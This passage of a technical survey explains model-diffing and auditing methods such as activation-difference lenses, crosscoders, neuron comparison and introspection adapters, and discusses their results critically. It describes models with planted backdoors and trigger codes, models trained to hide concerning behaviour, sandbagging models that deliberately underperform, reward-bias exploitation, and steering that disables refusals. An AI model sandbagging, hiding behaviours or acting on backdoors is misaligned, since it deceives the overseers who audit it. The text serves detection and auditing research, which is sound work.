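Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used two of these methods to work out what a model's fine-tuning was about without seeing the training data. They describe the procedure, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*:

1. Take 10,000 texts from a general collection, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and run them through the model before and after fine-tuning.
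2. At the middle layer, subtract the earlier model's activation from the later one's, for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each position. This gives five vectors.
4. Read each vector with the logit lens and a Patchscope, and keep the top 20 tokens from each.
5. Steer with the vectors. Add a multiple of one of them to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, and read the answers.

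For position j, the average is

δ(j) = average over texts x of [ h_after(x, j) − h_before(x, j) ]

Suppose three texts give the differences (2, 1), (2, −2) and (2, 1). Their average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps the first number, a shift that fine-tuning added every time, and cancels out the second, which depended on the text.

The raw difference may be too small or too large to have a sensible effect, so the last two steps multiply it by a scaling factor. For the Patchscope, Minder and colleagues tried 30 factors and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words. The example words in the prompt also affected the results, so they used three sets and kept only tokens that ranked reasonably high with all three. For steering, they looked for the largest factor that kept at least eight answers out of ten coherent.

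Choosing the most coherent list could make noise look meaningful. As a control, the researchers also read each model's average activations without subtracting one from the other. These lists contained far fewer words related to the fine-tuning than the lists from the differences. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope tokens from the differences were relevant, depending on the model. However, the language model that judged relevance had been given the subject of the fine-tuning, and two other judges agreed with it only moderately.

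One test model was Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On unrelated web text, the top five tokens from its activation differences included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began with "Triple the risk to make returns?" and went on to recommend high-growth stocks.

The method revealed less about a small Gemma model trained on documents full of false baking tips, such as using butter straight from the freezer and setting the oven to 450°F. The top tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science", and steering turned the joke into the title of a cake-baking method. These results showed that the training was about technical cookery, but not that the tips were wrong.

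The most surprising case was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. The top token, with a probability of 95%, was an arrow, presumably echoed from the Patchscope prompt. "Cat" came fifth, with "tiger" and "kitty" a little further down, so reading past the first few entries can help.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds the J-lens to the procedure. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by δ, the final vector should shift by about J · δ, so this version interprets the difference by its likely effect on the output.

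### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent based on GPT-5 to avoid relying on their own reading of the word lists. The agent received the tokens for all five positions, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of 20 requests. It could then ask both models a limited number of questions before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Competing agents received only ordinary answers and had to rely on questions. A second language model, which had been given the true purpose, graded each description from 1 to 5.

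The 33 fine-tuned models had between 1 and 32 billion weights:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One was the cat lover.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
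|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Grade 2 is a low bar. For a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the rough subject, such as "baking" for the cake model. For a model trained on bad medical advice, "medicine" was enough, even if the agent didn't notice that the advice was bad. Grade 4 for a false-fact model required the agent to identify about a quarter of the false facts in general terms, or a tenth exactly.

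The 1% can't be a share of the 33 models, because one model would be 3%. If it is a share of the 165 runs, it is only one or two runs. The paper's claim that its agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details is therefore based on a very small count. The result for broad subjects is more solid, with 30 models against about 13.

The sample also covers only 12 subjects. The 20 false-fact models come from five sets of facts, each taught to four different models, and the other models repeat subjects in the same way. The agents without ADL results did very well on the guessing-game models, which talked openly about the game when asked.

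A weaker agent, based on a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, found the broad subject for 97% of the models when it had ADL results and could ask five questions. With 50 questions and no ADL results, it found the subject for 12%. This suggests that the agent's success comes mostly from the word lists and steered answers. A stronger agent than those of 2025 might narrow the gap by asking better questions.

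In all of these tests, the "before" model was the chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned. For ten models fine-tuned on false facts, they also subtracted the activations of the original pre-trained model, from before any chat training. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades didn't differ significantly. This helps anyone who isn't sure which version a supplier started from.

A newer approach trains a model to describe activation differences in sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this approach did worse than the ADL on models trained on bad advice, possibly because its descriptions focused more on the format of the training data than on its subject.

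### Why training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing "baking" whatever the text is. Training doesn't discourage this, because it never includes a text about anything else.

To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced one part of the fine-tuned model's activation. They kept everything except the component along δ, which they took from the earlier model:

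h_new = P · h_before + (I − P) · h_after, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P picks out the component of a vector along δ, and I − P picks out the rest. If δ points along the first axis, the earlier activation is (1, 3) and the later one is (5, 2), then the new activation is (1, 2). The model finishes its computation from this new activation, and the researchers compare its prediction loss with the loss before the change. If they are right, removing the shift should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on general text.

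They tried this with three of the false-fact subjects on a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. On general text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama but got slightly worse for Gemma. Replacing the component along unrelated directions had about the same effect on Gemma, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed this model so much that almost any replacement disrupted it. The expected improvement on general text therefore has clear support from two of the three models.

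"Overfitting" usually means that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. The shift in this experiment is slightly different because it helps with the fine-tuning documents but interferes elsewhere. That is closer to the forgetting discussed in the first section, as Minder and colleagues also note.

Most of the test models used LoRA, but the trace also appears with full fine-tuning. It was slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three models on three subjects this way. They also tried preventing a model from using the five directions during fine-tuning. This weakened the trace only modestly, presumably because the model encoded the same information in other directions.

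### When the trace fades

If the trace appears because all the training texts share a subject, adding other texts should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in different amounts of general web text. Adding 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of the two, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text as documents, steered answers were hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than ordinary answers were, although a few relevant tokens still appeared in Qwen.

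Llama lost its trace with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. Learning fell much less in Qwen and Gemma, so these two models could learn false facts without the ADL detecting them. Mixing ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training also weakened the trace, though not enough to make the agent fail, and the models still misbehaved.

Broad training leaves much less to find. The researchers compared the chat and pre-trained versions of three models and found no clear trace of chat training. The one exception was a group of seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen, with meanings such as "under the condition", and their connection to chat is unclear.

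The most realistic examples in the study were three versions of a Qwen model for images and text, which another team had adapted to biomedical images, food and satellite pictures. Their training data was more varied than the false-fact documents. Relevant tokens almost disappeared, and steering had only a small effect. Even so, an agent with the ADL results and no questions clearly did better than one with 50 questions and no ADL results.

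The first agent did worse when it was allowed five questions. It couldn't send images, so it described imaginary ones and asked both models about them, and the models gave similar answers. When the researchers tried a much simpler prompt by hand, "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, the original model typically refused, while the fine-tuned model often described the sort of image it had trained on.

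### Using it on an ordinary domain model

Suppose the hospital group from earlier sections fine-tunes a text-generating model only on pathology reports, so that it can write summaries. The ADL would probably return words like "specimen" and "carcinoma", from which the group would learn nothing new. The method is more useful for a model from an outside supplier who hasn't documented the training data. It could also reveal something unexpected in the group's own data, such as thousands of billing forms that someone exported along with the reports.

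A strong trace can also be a sign of side effects, because it means the model leans towards pathology even on unrelated text. This matters if staff will also use the model to draft letters or answer general questions. The group could mix general text into the training data, starting with perhaps one text for every ten reports, and measure both the trace and the quality of the summaries. If the summaries get worse, as the false facts did in Llama, the group can try a different mixture.

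The calculation takes little compute, because it requires only the first five tokens of each text, or 50,000 tokens per model. Judging the word lists fairly is harder, because someone who knows that a model was fine-tuned on pathology will see pathology in a vague list. One remedy is to produce lists for several models with different subjects and ask a colleague who doesn't know which list came from which model to match each list to a subject.

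A faint or missing trace is weak evidence, because it could mean that fine-tuning changed little, that the training data was varied, or that the change appears only in certain texts. The margin classifier that relied on one hospital's template is an example of the last case. Web pages don't contain the template, so the classifier's reliance on it may leave no trace in an average over web pages. Running the comparison on reports with and without the template would be a better test.

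The ADL would be awkward to use on that classifier in any case. The classifier outputs two labels, so there is no text to steer. Reading its activations as words would require the word-prediction layer from the original BERT, and none of the experiments above did this with a classifier. The edits and probes from earlier sections are better methods to try first.

Even for a text-generating model, the average combines everything that fine-tuning changed into one vector per position, and a strong subject can hide a weaker one. For example, when Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original pre-trained models, the differences included all of chat training as well as the false facts, but the false facts still dominated. Separating several changes requires a method that gives each one its own feature, such as a crosscoder.

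## Comparing two models feature by feature

To find out what fine-tuning added, a user could train one sparse autoencoder on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, then look for features that appear only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. Many of the differences would be noise, because an autoencoder's features also depend on its random starting values. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning both dictionaries at once, so every feature in one has a counterpart in the other.

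### One set of features, two dictionaries

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They used it mainly to follow features through the layers of a single model, but it also works on two models:

1. Run the same text through both models and record each token's activation at a chosen layer, x_base and x_ft.
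2. Compute a single set of scores from both activations: f = ReLU(E_base x_base + E_ft x_ft + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Rebuild each activation from those scores, using a separate dictionary of directions for each model: x̂_base = c_base + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,base and x̂_ft = c_ft + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,ft.
4. Adjust the encoders and dictionaries to reduce a joint loss, and repeat.

The loss is

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_ft − x̂_ft‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

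The last term is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its score and the lengths of its two directions.

A feature that matters only to the fine-tuned model has no use for a direction in the base model, so training tends to shorten that direction. The usual measure of this is the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

A feature with lengths of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned one has R = 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, so it counts as new. If the lengths are equal, R is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. A value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed the feature. R has no natural cut-off. When Lindsey and colleagues compared activations before and after a feed-forward block, they treated 0.3 to 0.7 as stable and called the range arbitrary.

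The ratio also doesn't measure direction. If fine-tuning rotated a feature by 90 degrees without changing its length, R would still be 0.5, so it helps to check the angle between the two directions too.

Both models have to process identical text, which is awkward when one of them is a chat model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The input text marks the speakers with ordinary words because Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model. However, some chat features may respond mostly to the template's control tokens, and a crosscoder that never receives those tokens could miss these features.

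### When a shared feature looks new

The sparsity penalty can distort R. Suppose a feature has a score of 1, and its true contribution has a length of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature, so R should be 1/1.4, or 0.71. With λ = 0.8, training sets the base length to the value of w that minimises (0.4 − w)² + 0.8w, which is w = 0. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the fine-tuned model. R is then 0.6/(0 + 0.6) = 1, which wrongly indicates that fine-tuning created the feature.

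Something similar can happen to a feature that fine-tuning didn't change. Suppose both models represent "tumour margin" with a length of 1. The penalty is λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ for a single shared feature and λ + λ = 2λ for two separate features, one for each model. Because the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature, training may produce the separate pair instead, and one of the two then has R = 1.

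These effects are called shrinkage and latent decoupling. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) linked them to the penalty and replaced it with a rule called BatchTopK. The rule multiplies each score by the sum of the feature's two lengths, then keeps the n × k largest results in a batch of n tokens. The loss contains only the reconstruction errors and a term that reactivates unused features.

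Without a penalty on length, the base direction in the first example can keep its length of 0.4. In the "tumour margin" example, the shared feature ranks higher than either member of the pair (2 versus 1) and takes up one place instead of two.

BatchTopK doesn't remove every ambiguity, because the two models still share a single score for each feature. Suppose the base model uses a "financial risk" direction only on texts about money, while the fine-tuned model uses the same direction on everything. On a recipe, the score would have to be high to rebuild the fine-tuned model's activation and zero to rebuild the base model's. The crosscoder can handle this by adding a feature with almost no length in the base model. That feature's R will be near 1, so it will look new, even though fine-tuning changed only when the model uses the direction. A user can catch such cases by checking whether a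 "new" direction closely matches one that the base model already had.

New features are also hard to name. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things. Their designated shared feature (DSF) crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for features that have the same direction in both models, and lets more of these shared features be active at once. They are meant to absorb the common patterns and leave the rest of the dictionary for real differences.

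### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder can also miss what fine-tuning added. If fine-tuning adds a shift with a squared length of 4 to the activations on one token in a hundred, ignoring the shift adds only 0.04 to the average error per token. A feature for a common phrase may reduce the error by much more, so training favours that feature. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this is why ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tuning, where the training data has a single subject.

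Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two activations, Δ = x_ft − x_base:

delta loss = ‖Δ − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢ,ft − dᵢ,base)‖²

The sum covers only non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary. If the two models' activations are (3, 4) and (3, 5), their difference Δ is (0, 1). A feature with the same direction in both models doesn't help predict Δ, even if it explains the activations themselves well. The other 20% is for shared features, and more of those can be active at once.

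Kassem and colleagues also chose training text that would show the differences between the two models. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt with its answer through both models. These prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data itself.

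They tested the method on ten models of the kinds used for the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). For each model, they took the three non-shared features most skewed towards the fine-tuned model and examined them by steering and by reading the highest-scoring passages. The table shows where each method found a feature tied to the trained behaviour.

| Method | Bad advice, Qwen (3 models) | Bad advice, Llama (3) | False facts (2) | Secret word (1) | Cat preference (1) | Total |
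|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DSF crosscoder | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of four for the k = 200 version. Delta-Crosscoder did best with either total, but its lead is less broad than "ten against six" suggests, because three of the four models that the DSF crosscoder missed are the same Llama model trained on three kinds of bad advice. Whatever made one of them difficult probably made the others difficult too.

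Whether a result counted as a success was also partly a matter of judgement. On the model that preferred cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. On the secret-word model, steering produced riddles and refusals but not the word "gold", which appeared in the highest-scoring passages.

Other results were clearer. The original model correctly said no when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but steering it with the cake feature made it say yes. Each bad-advice model had one feature that increased harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Turning up the refusal feature made a model decline harmless requests, and turning it down made it comply with harmful ones.

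Kassem and colleagues take the effect of steering on the original model as a sign that the fine-tuned behaviour was already latent in it. This is plausible for harmful answers in general, but less convincing for the false fact about oven temperature, because the vector they added may have introduced that fact.

Two identical copies of Llama were compared to check whether the method reports differences that don't exist. Every non-shared feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A better test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same data in a different order, since they would have small but meaningless differences. In the ten comparisons between different models, usually only the top feature of the three had a systematic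 effect, so users will probably have to discard some candidates.

Finally, Kassem and colleagues compared the method with the ADL. A language model received five high-scoring passages and two steered answers for each model and tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its grades were similar to the ADL's best reported grades on false facts and bad advice, equal on the secret word, and lower on the cat preference. The passages may have helped more than they would in practice, because the crosscoder's training text normally included the fine-tuning data. They report that leaving this data out did not qualitatively change their results.

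The Delta-Crosscoder paper also claims that its method takes less time overall because it doesn't need an agent to question the model. But the ADL agent usually found the broad subject without asking any questions, and the ADL has no dictionary to train. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is that it can separate one change from another, as it did with harmful answers and refusals.

### Models with different architectures

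The ADL can't subtract activations from unrelated models, because the numbers in them don't correspond. A crosscoder has a separate encoder and dictionary for each model, so in principle it can compare any two. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first attempt at this, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to line up the activations. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats.

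The dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides its dictionary into Llama-only features, Qwen-only features and shared features. It fixes the Qwen direction of every Llama-only feature at zero, and does the same to the Llama direction of every Qwen-only feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, features are only more or less specific to one model. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89.

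The first test of the DFC used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The DFC found more of those 102 than either an ordinary crosscoder or a DSF crosscoder, especially with small dictionaries, but it also produced more false positives. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which supports the argument that joint reconstruction favours common patterns.

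For the real models there was no list of correct answers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an indirect test:

1. Train a linear map that translates activations from one model into the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Translate a feature's direction with this map.
3. Steer one model with the original direction and the other with the translation.
4. Have a language model rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

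A score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored near 5, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's exclusive features scored 1. Shared features from the two designs had almost the same scores. A high score could also mean the linear map translated a direction badly, so it is evidence of exclusivity but not proof. The designs performed almost equally on standard measures. Both explained 81.7% of the variance, and 5.0% of the DFC's features were inactive, compared with 5.6% of the ordinary crosscoder's.

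One of the Qwen-only features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a prompt about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up produced propaganda, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. A Llama-only feature made Llama assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

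The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work. They made a less expected discovery when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which they hadn't known to look for. When they turned the feature up, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model tried to recite protected texts but mostly made them up.

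These examples are selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. The results also vary between runs. With three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the more specific pro-China features each appeared only twice. Even when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still have the concept. Llama presumably has information about the Chinese government's positions but doesn't represent it along a matching direction.

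The DFC may not suit comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with such pairs in preliminary experiments. One possible reason is that when two models are nearly identical, the reserved features have little to represent and end up duplicating shared concepts.

### Reusing a dictionary, or doing without one

Stage-wise diffing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, starts from a finished dictionary for the base model and trains it further. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so a user can measure how much its direction has changed. New text can also change a feature's direction, so the method changes the text and the model one at a time. For the margin classifier, a user would first train the dictionary further on pathology reports with the base model's activations, then switch to the fine-tuned model's activations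 on the same reports. A feature whose direction changes mainly after the switch is a good candidate for something fine-tuning changed. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the training and experiments take less than an hour on one gaming graphics card. The method needs a dictionary that already fits the base model, and a concept missing from that dictionary can appear only by taking over an existing feature.

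*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares models without a dictionary. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, Shone and Dunlap compare each feed-forward neuron in the fine-tuned model with the neuron in the same position in the base model. Their test models had three kinds of planted behaviour. Some had backdoors, where a trigger in the text sets off a hidden behaviour. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it.

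Shone and Dunlap wanted to find the neurons behind each trained behaviour, then build auditing methods that could find the behaviour from the weights. They interpreted each neuron using the passages that activate it most, an automated description and the words that the J-lens gives for its output. They selected the relevant neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training, and that the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

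A little algebra makes "reuse" more precise. If a is a neuron's activation and w is its output vector, fine-tuning changes the neuron's contribution by

a_ft w_ft − a_base w_base = (a_ft − a_base) w_base + a_ft (w_ft − w_base)

The first term on the right is the old output at a different strength, and the rest is a change in the output itself. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3 while its vector moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The total change is (2, 0.3), of which (2, 0) comes from the higher activation and (0, 0.3) from the new direction. Most of the change is therefore the neuron's old output at greater strength. If most of the neurons behind a behaviour are like this, their labels from the base model will still be useful after fine-tuning.

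Reuse of existing directions would also explain some of the problems with crosscoders. If fine-tuning mainly changes when the model uses those directions, a search for new ones will find few or, as in the "financial risk" example, label old ones as new.

Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and where the forgetting generalised, it seemed to work through something like a backdoor. They also used neurons from open models to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

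A large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, as inneratom-ai found, so an auditor has to rank the differences and read only the top of the list. That works best if a few neurons account for most of the behaviour. If a LoRA adapter changes only the attention matrices, comparing the neurons' weights finds no differences, because only their activations have changed.

### Which comparison is worth the cost

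For a narrow change in a text-generating model, it makes sense to start with a method that requires no training. The ADL uses 50,000 tokens per model, while Delta-Crosscoder uses 200 million. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output logits and also identifies the fine-tuning subject of several of the same test models. For the model that prefers cats, it found tokens such as "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

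Comparing neurons is a reasonable next step if the user has the base model's weights and wants to know which parts of the network changed. It is also the most practical of these methods for the margin classifier. A classifier of BERT's size has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, few enough that a user can run the same reports through both versions, rank the neurons by how much their activations changed, and read the reports behind the largest changes. Delta-Crosscoder would lose part of its training data because a classifier can't write answers to prompts. The San Francisco reports would also amount to less than 1% of the text that Kassem and colleagues used.

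Stage-wise diffing is worth considering when the base model already has a good dictionary, especially if the team fine-tunes that model repeatedly and wants to track the same features across versions.

Training a crosscoder makes more sense when a model has changed in several ways at once, or a team is replacing one supplier's model with another's and can't subtract their activations. For two 8-billion-weight models like Llama and Qwen, an ordinary crosscoder with 131,072 features has about 2 billion weights. Storing 100 million pairs of activations at two bytes per number would take about 1.6 terabytes, although a program can compute them as needed instead. The budget should cover at least two or three training runs, since a single run could have missed the American feature in Llama.

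## Getting descriptions of learned behaviour in plain language

The earlier methods return features, word lists and scores that someone still has to interpret, while newer methods return sentences. Some add an adapter to the fine-tuned model so that the model can answer questions about what it learned. Others leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and train a second model to put its activations into words. These descriptions are easy to read, but even a fluent one can be completely wrong.

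### Training a model to describe what it learned

Asking a fine-tuned model what it learned often fails. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to bring up a secret topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a certain code. They asked each model what topic it had been trained on, leaving out the code. A second model turned each answer into a guess at the topic, and a judge model scored the guess from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged only 1.21.

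Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains an adapter to do better:

1. Choose a behaviour and write a description of it. Instruct an ordinary model to behave that way and collect its answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on those answers, leaving out the instruction. The description from step 1 is now the correct description of this copy.
3. Repeat with thousands of behaviours.
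4. Train one LoRA adapter for all the copies. At each step, attach it to a copy, ask what the copy learned, and adjust only the adapter so that the correct description becomes more likely.
5. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

The loss for adapter A is

loss(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(descriptionᵢ | question; base + changeᵢ + A)

where changeᵢ is the difference between copy i's weights and the base model's. The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so the adapter can do well only if its output depends on changeᵢ.

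Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. It scored 4.76 on Qwen3-4B and at least 4.58 on models that responded to an invisible character instead of a code. Another adapter, trained to write the headline behind a hundred invented news stories, scored 4.22.

However, neither adapter worked on the other's models. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, about the same as no adapter. The method also failed to recover the secret codes. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to output the code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 test models right on any of five base models. This is no better than chance, since guessing a three-digit code would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

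### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more varied training models and a larger base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built 682 models in eight categories. Some had odd habits or backdoors, and others followed a crude rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The adapter used in most of the main tests was trained on six of the categories.

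They also added a stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They trained the adapter on 90% of the behaviours, then had it describe models with the remaining 10%. A judge scored each description from 1 to 10. Shenoy and colleagues paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least two points lower, and added pairs that set the true description against one of an unrelated behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs, uses the loss

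−log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the better description and y⁻ the worse one. A description's probability was p₀ before this stage and is p now. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the better description and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

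| Test | With the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, 56 models trained to hide a concerning behaviour | An agent identified 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| A model with 52 related behaviours | 16 found | 2 without the adapter |
| New behaviours from familiar categories, Qwen3 | 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights, 77.3% at 14 billion | Under 10% without the adapter, at every size |
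| Answers that claim sandbagging | 33.0% on two models that sandbag | 15.8% on models that don't |

The agent in the AuditBench test could chat with the model as well as use the adapter, and it needed only one of its ten guesses to be correct. The 59% is therefore not the chance that any one description is right. The adapter's lead over the next-best tool is also modest, although the best tool that examines a model's internals reached only 44%.

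The model with 52 behaviours had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, like the one in the J-lens test. The adapter found 16 of the behaviours, but in answers to 100 questions it never mentioned their common cause, the pursuit of high reward scores. This may be because each model used to train the adapter came with a description of a single behaviour, not an explanation of how several behaviours were related.

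Accuracy on familiar categories is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one to seven categories of behaviour. As they added categories, accuracy on new behaviours from those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%, but the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. The two sandbagging models came from an earlier study in which ten detection methods had all failed, so the difference between 33.0% and 15.8% is encouraging. But if one model in ten sandbags, only about 19% of the answers that claim sandbagging would come from a model that does it. The details were also usually wrong, because the adapter tended to describe the password-protected sandbagging from its own training examples. With only two sandbagging models and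 no harmless ones for comparison, it is unclear how much the rate of such claims varies from model to model.

False reports are a general problem. Shenoy and colleagues found that on models without the trained behaviours, the adapter tended to falsely report behaviours like those in its training set, especially on the unmodified base model. One likely reason is that every model used to train the adapter had a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer.

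### Changes that nobody planned

A developer who fine-tunes a customer-support model may unintentionally weaken its refusals. DIT and introspection adapters can't learn from such cases directly, because their training needs a description chosen in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues instead measured the change after fine-tuning. Their paper, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), reports results for 213 fine-tuned models that people had shared on Hugging Face for various purposes.

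Each fine-tuned model and its base received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge scored their compliance from 1 to 5. If a base model averages 1.8 on requests about cyberattacks and the fine-tuned model averages 2.6, the shift is +0.8 and the model has become riskier in that category. An adapter then learns to report the direction and size of the shift in each category.

They also redesigned the adapter. At each layer, a standard introspection adapter transforms only the layer's input. The new version, the delta-aware introspection adapter (DAIA), receives the base weights' output h and the fine-tuning adapter's contribution Δh separately:

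layer output = h + B [ A₁ · norm(h) ; A₂ · norm(Δh) ]

The semicolon means the two results are joined end to end, and A₁, A₂ and B are learned during training. The method requires fine-tuning that keeps its change separate from the base weights, as LoRA does.

The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for models that weren't in its training set.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
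|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common training answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

On new categories, the standard adapter was less accurate than a baseline that always gives the same answer. DAIA clearly beat this baseline on Qwen but barely beat it on Gemma. Accuracy favours a constant answer when one label is common, and both adapters beat the baseline on macro-F1. But on Gemma's new categories, DAIA's macro-F1 was only 26.3, compared with 36.7 for the standard adapter.

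Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish a practical advantage over probes. Adapters can also write reports on how the behaviour changed, and these were much better than reports from the fine-tuned models alone. But anyone with a single model to check can run the safety requests directly, which is how the researchers got their correct answers. The adapter makes more sense for screening many models.

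### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by adding a LoRA adapter to a copy of the model under study. The user runs the original model on some text and records its activations, then gives the oracle a question with a placeholder for each one. Near the start of the oracle's computation, the program adds the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

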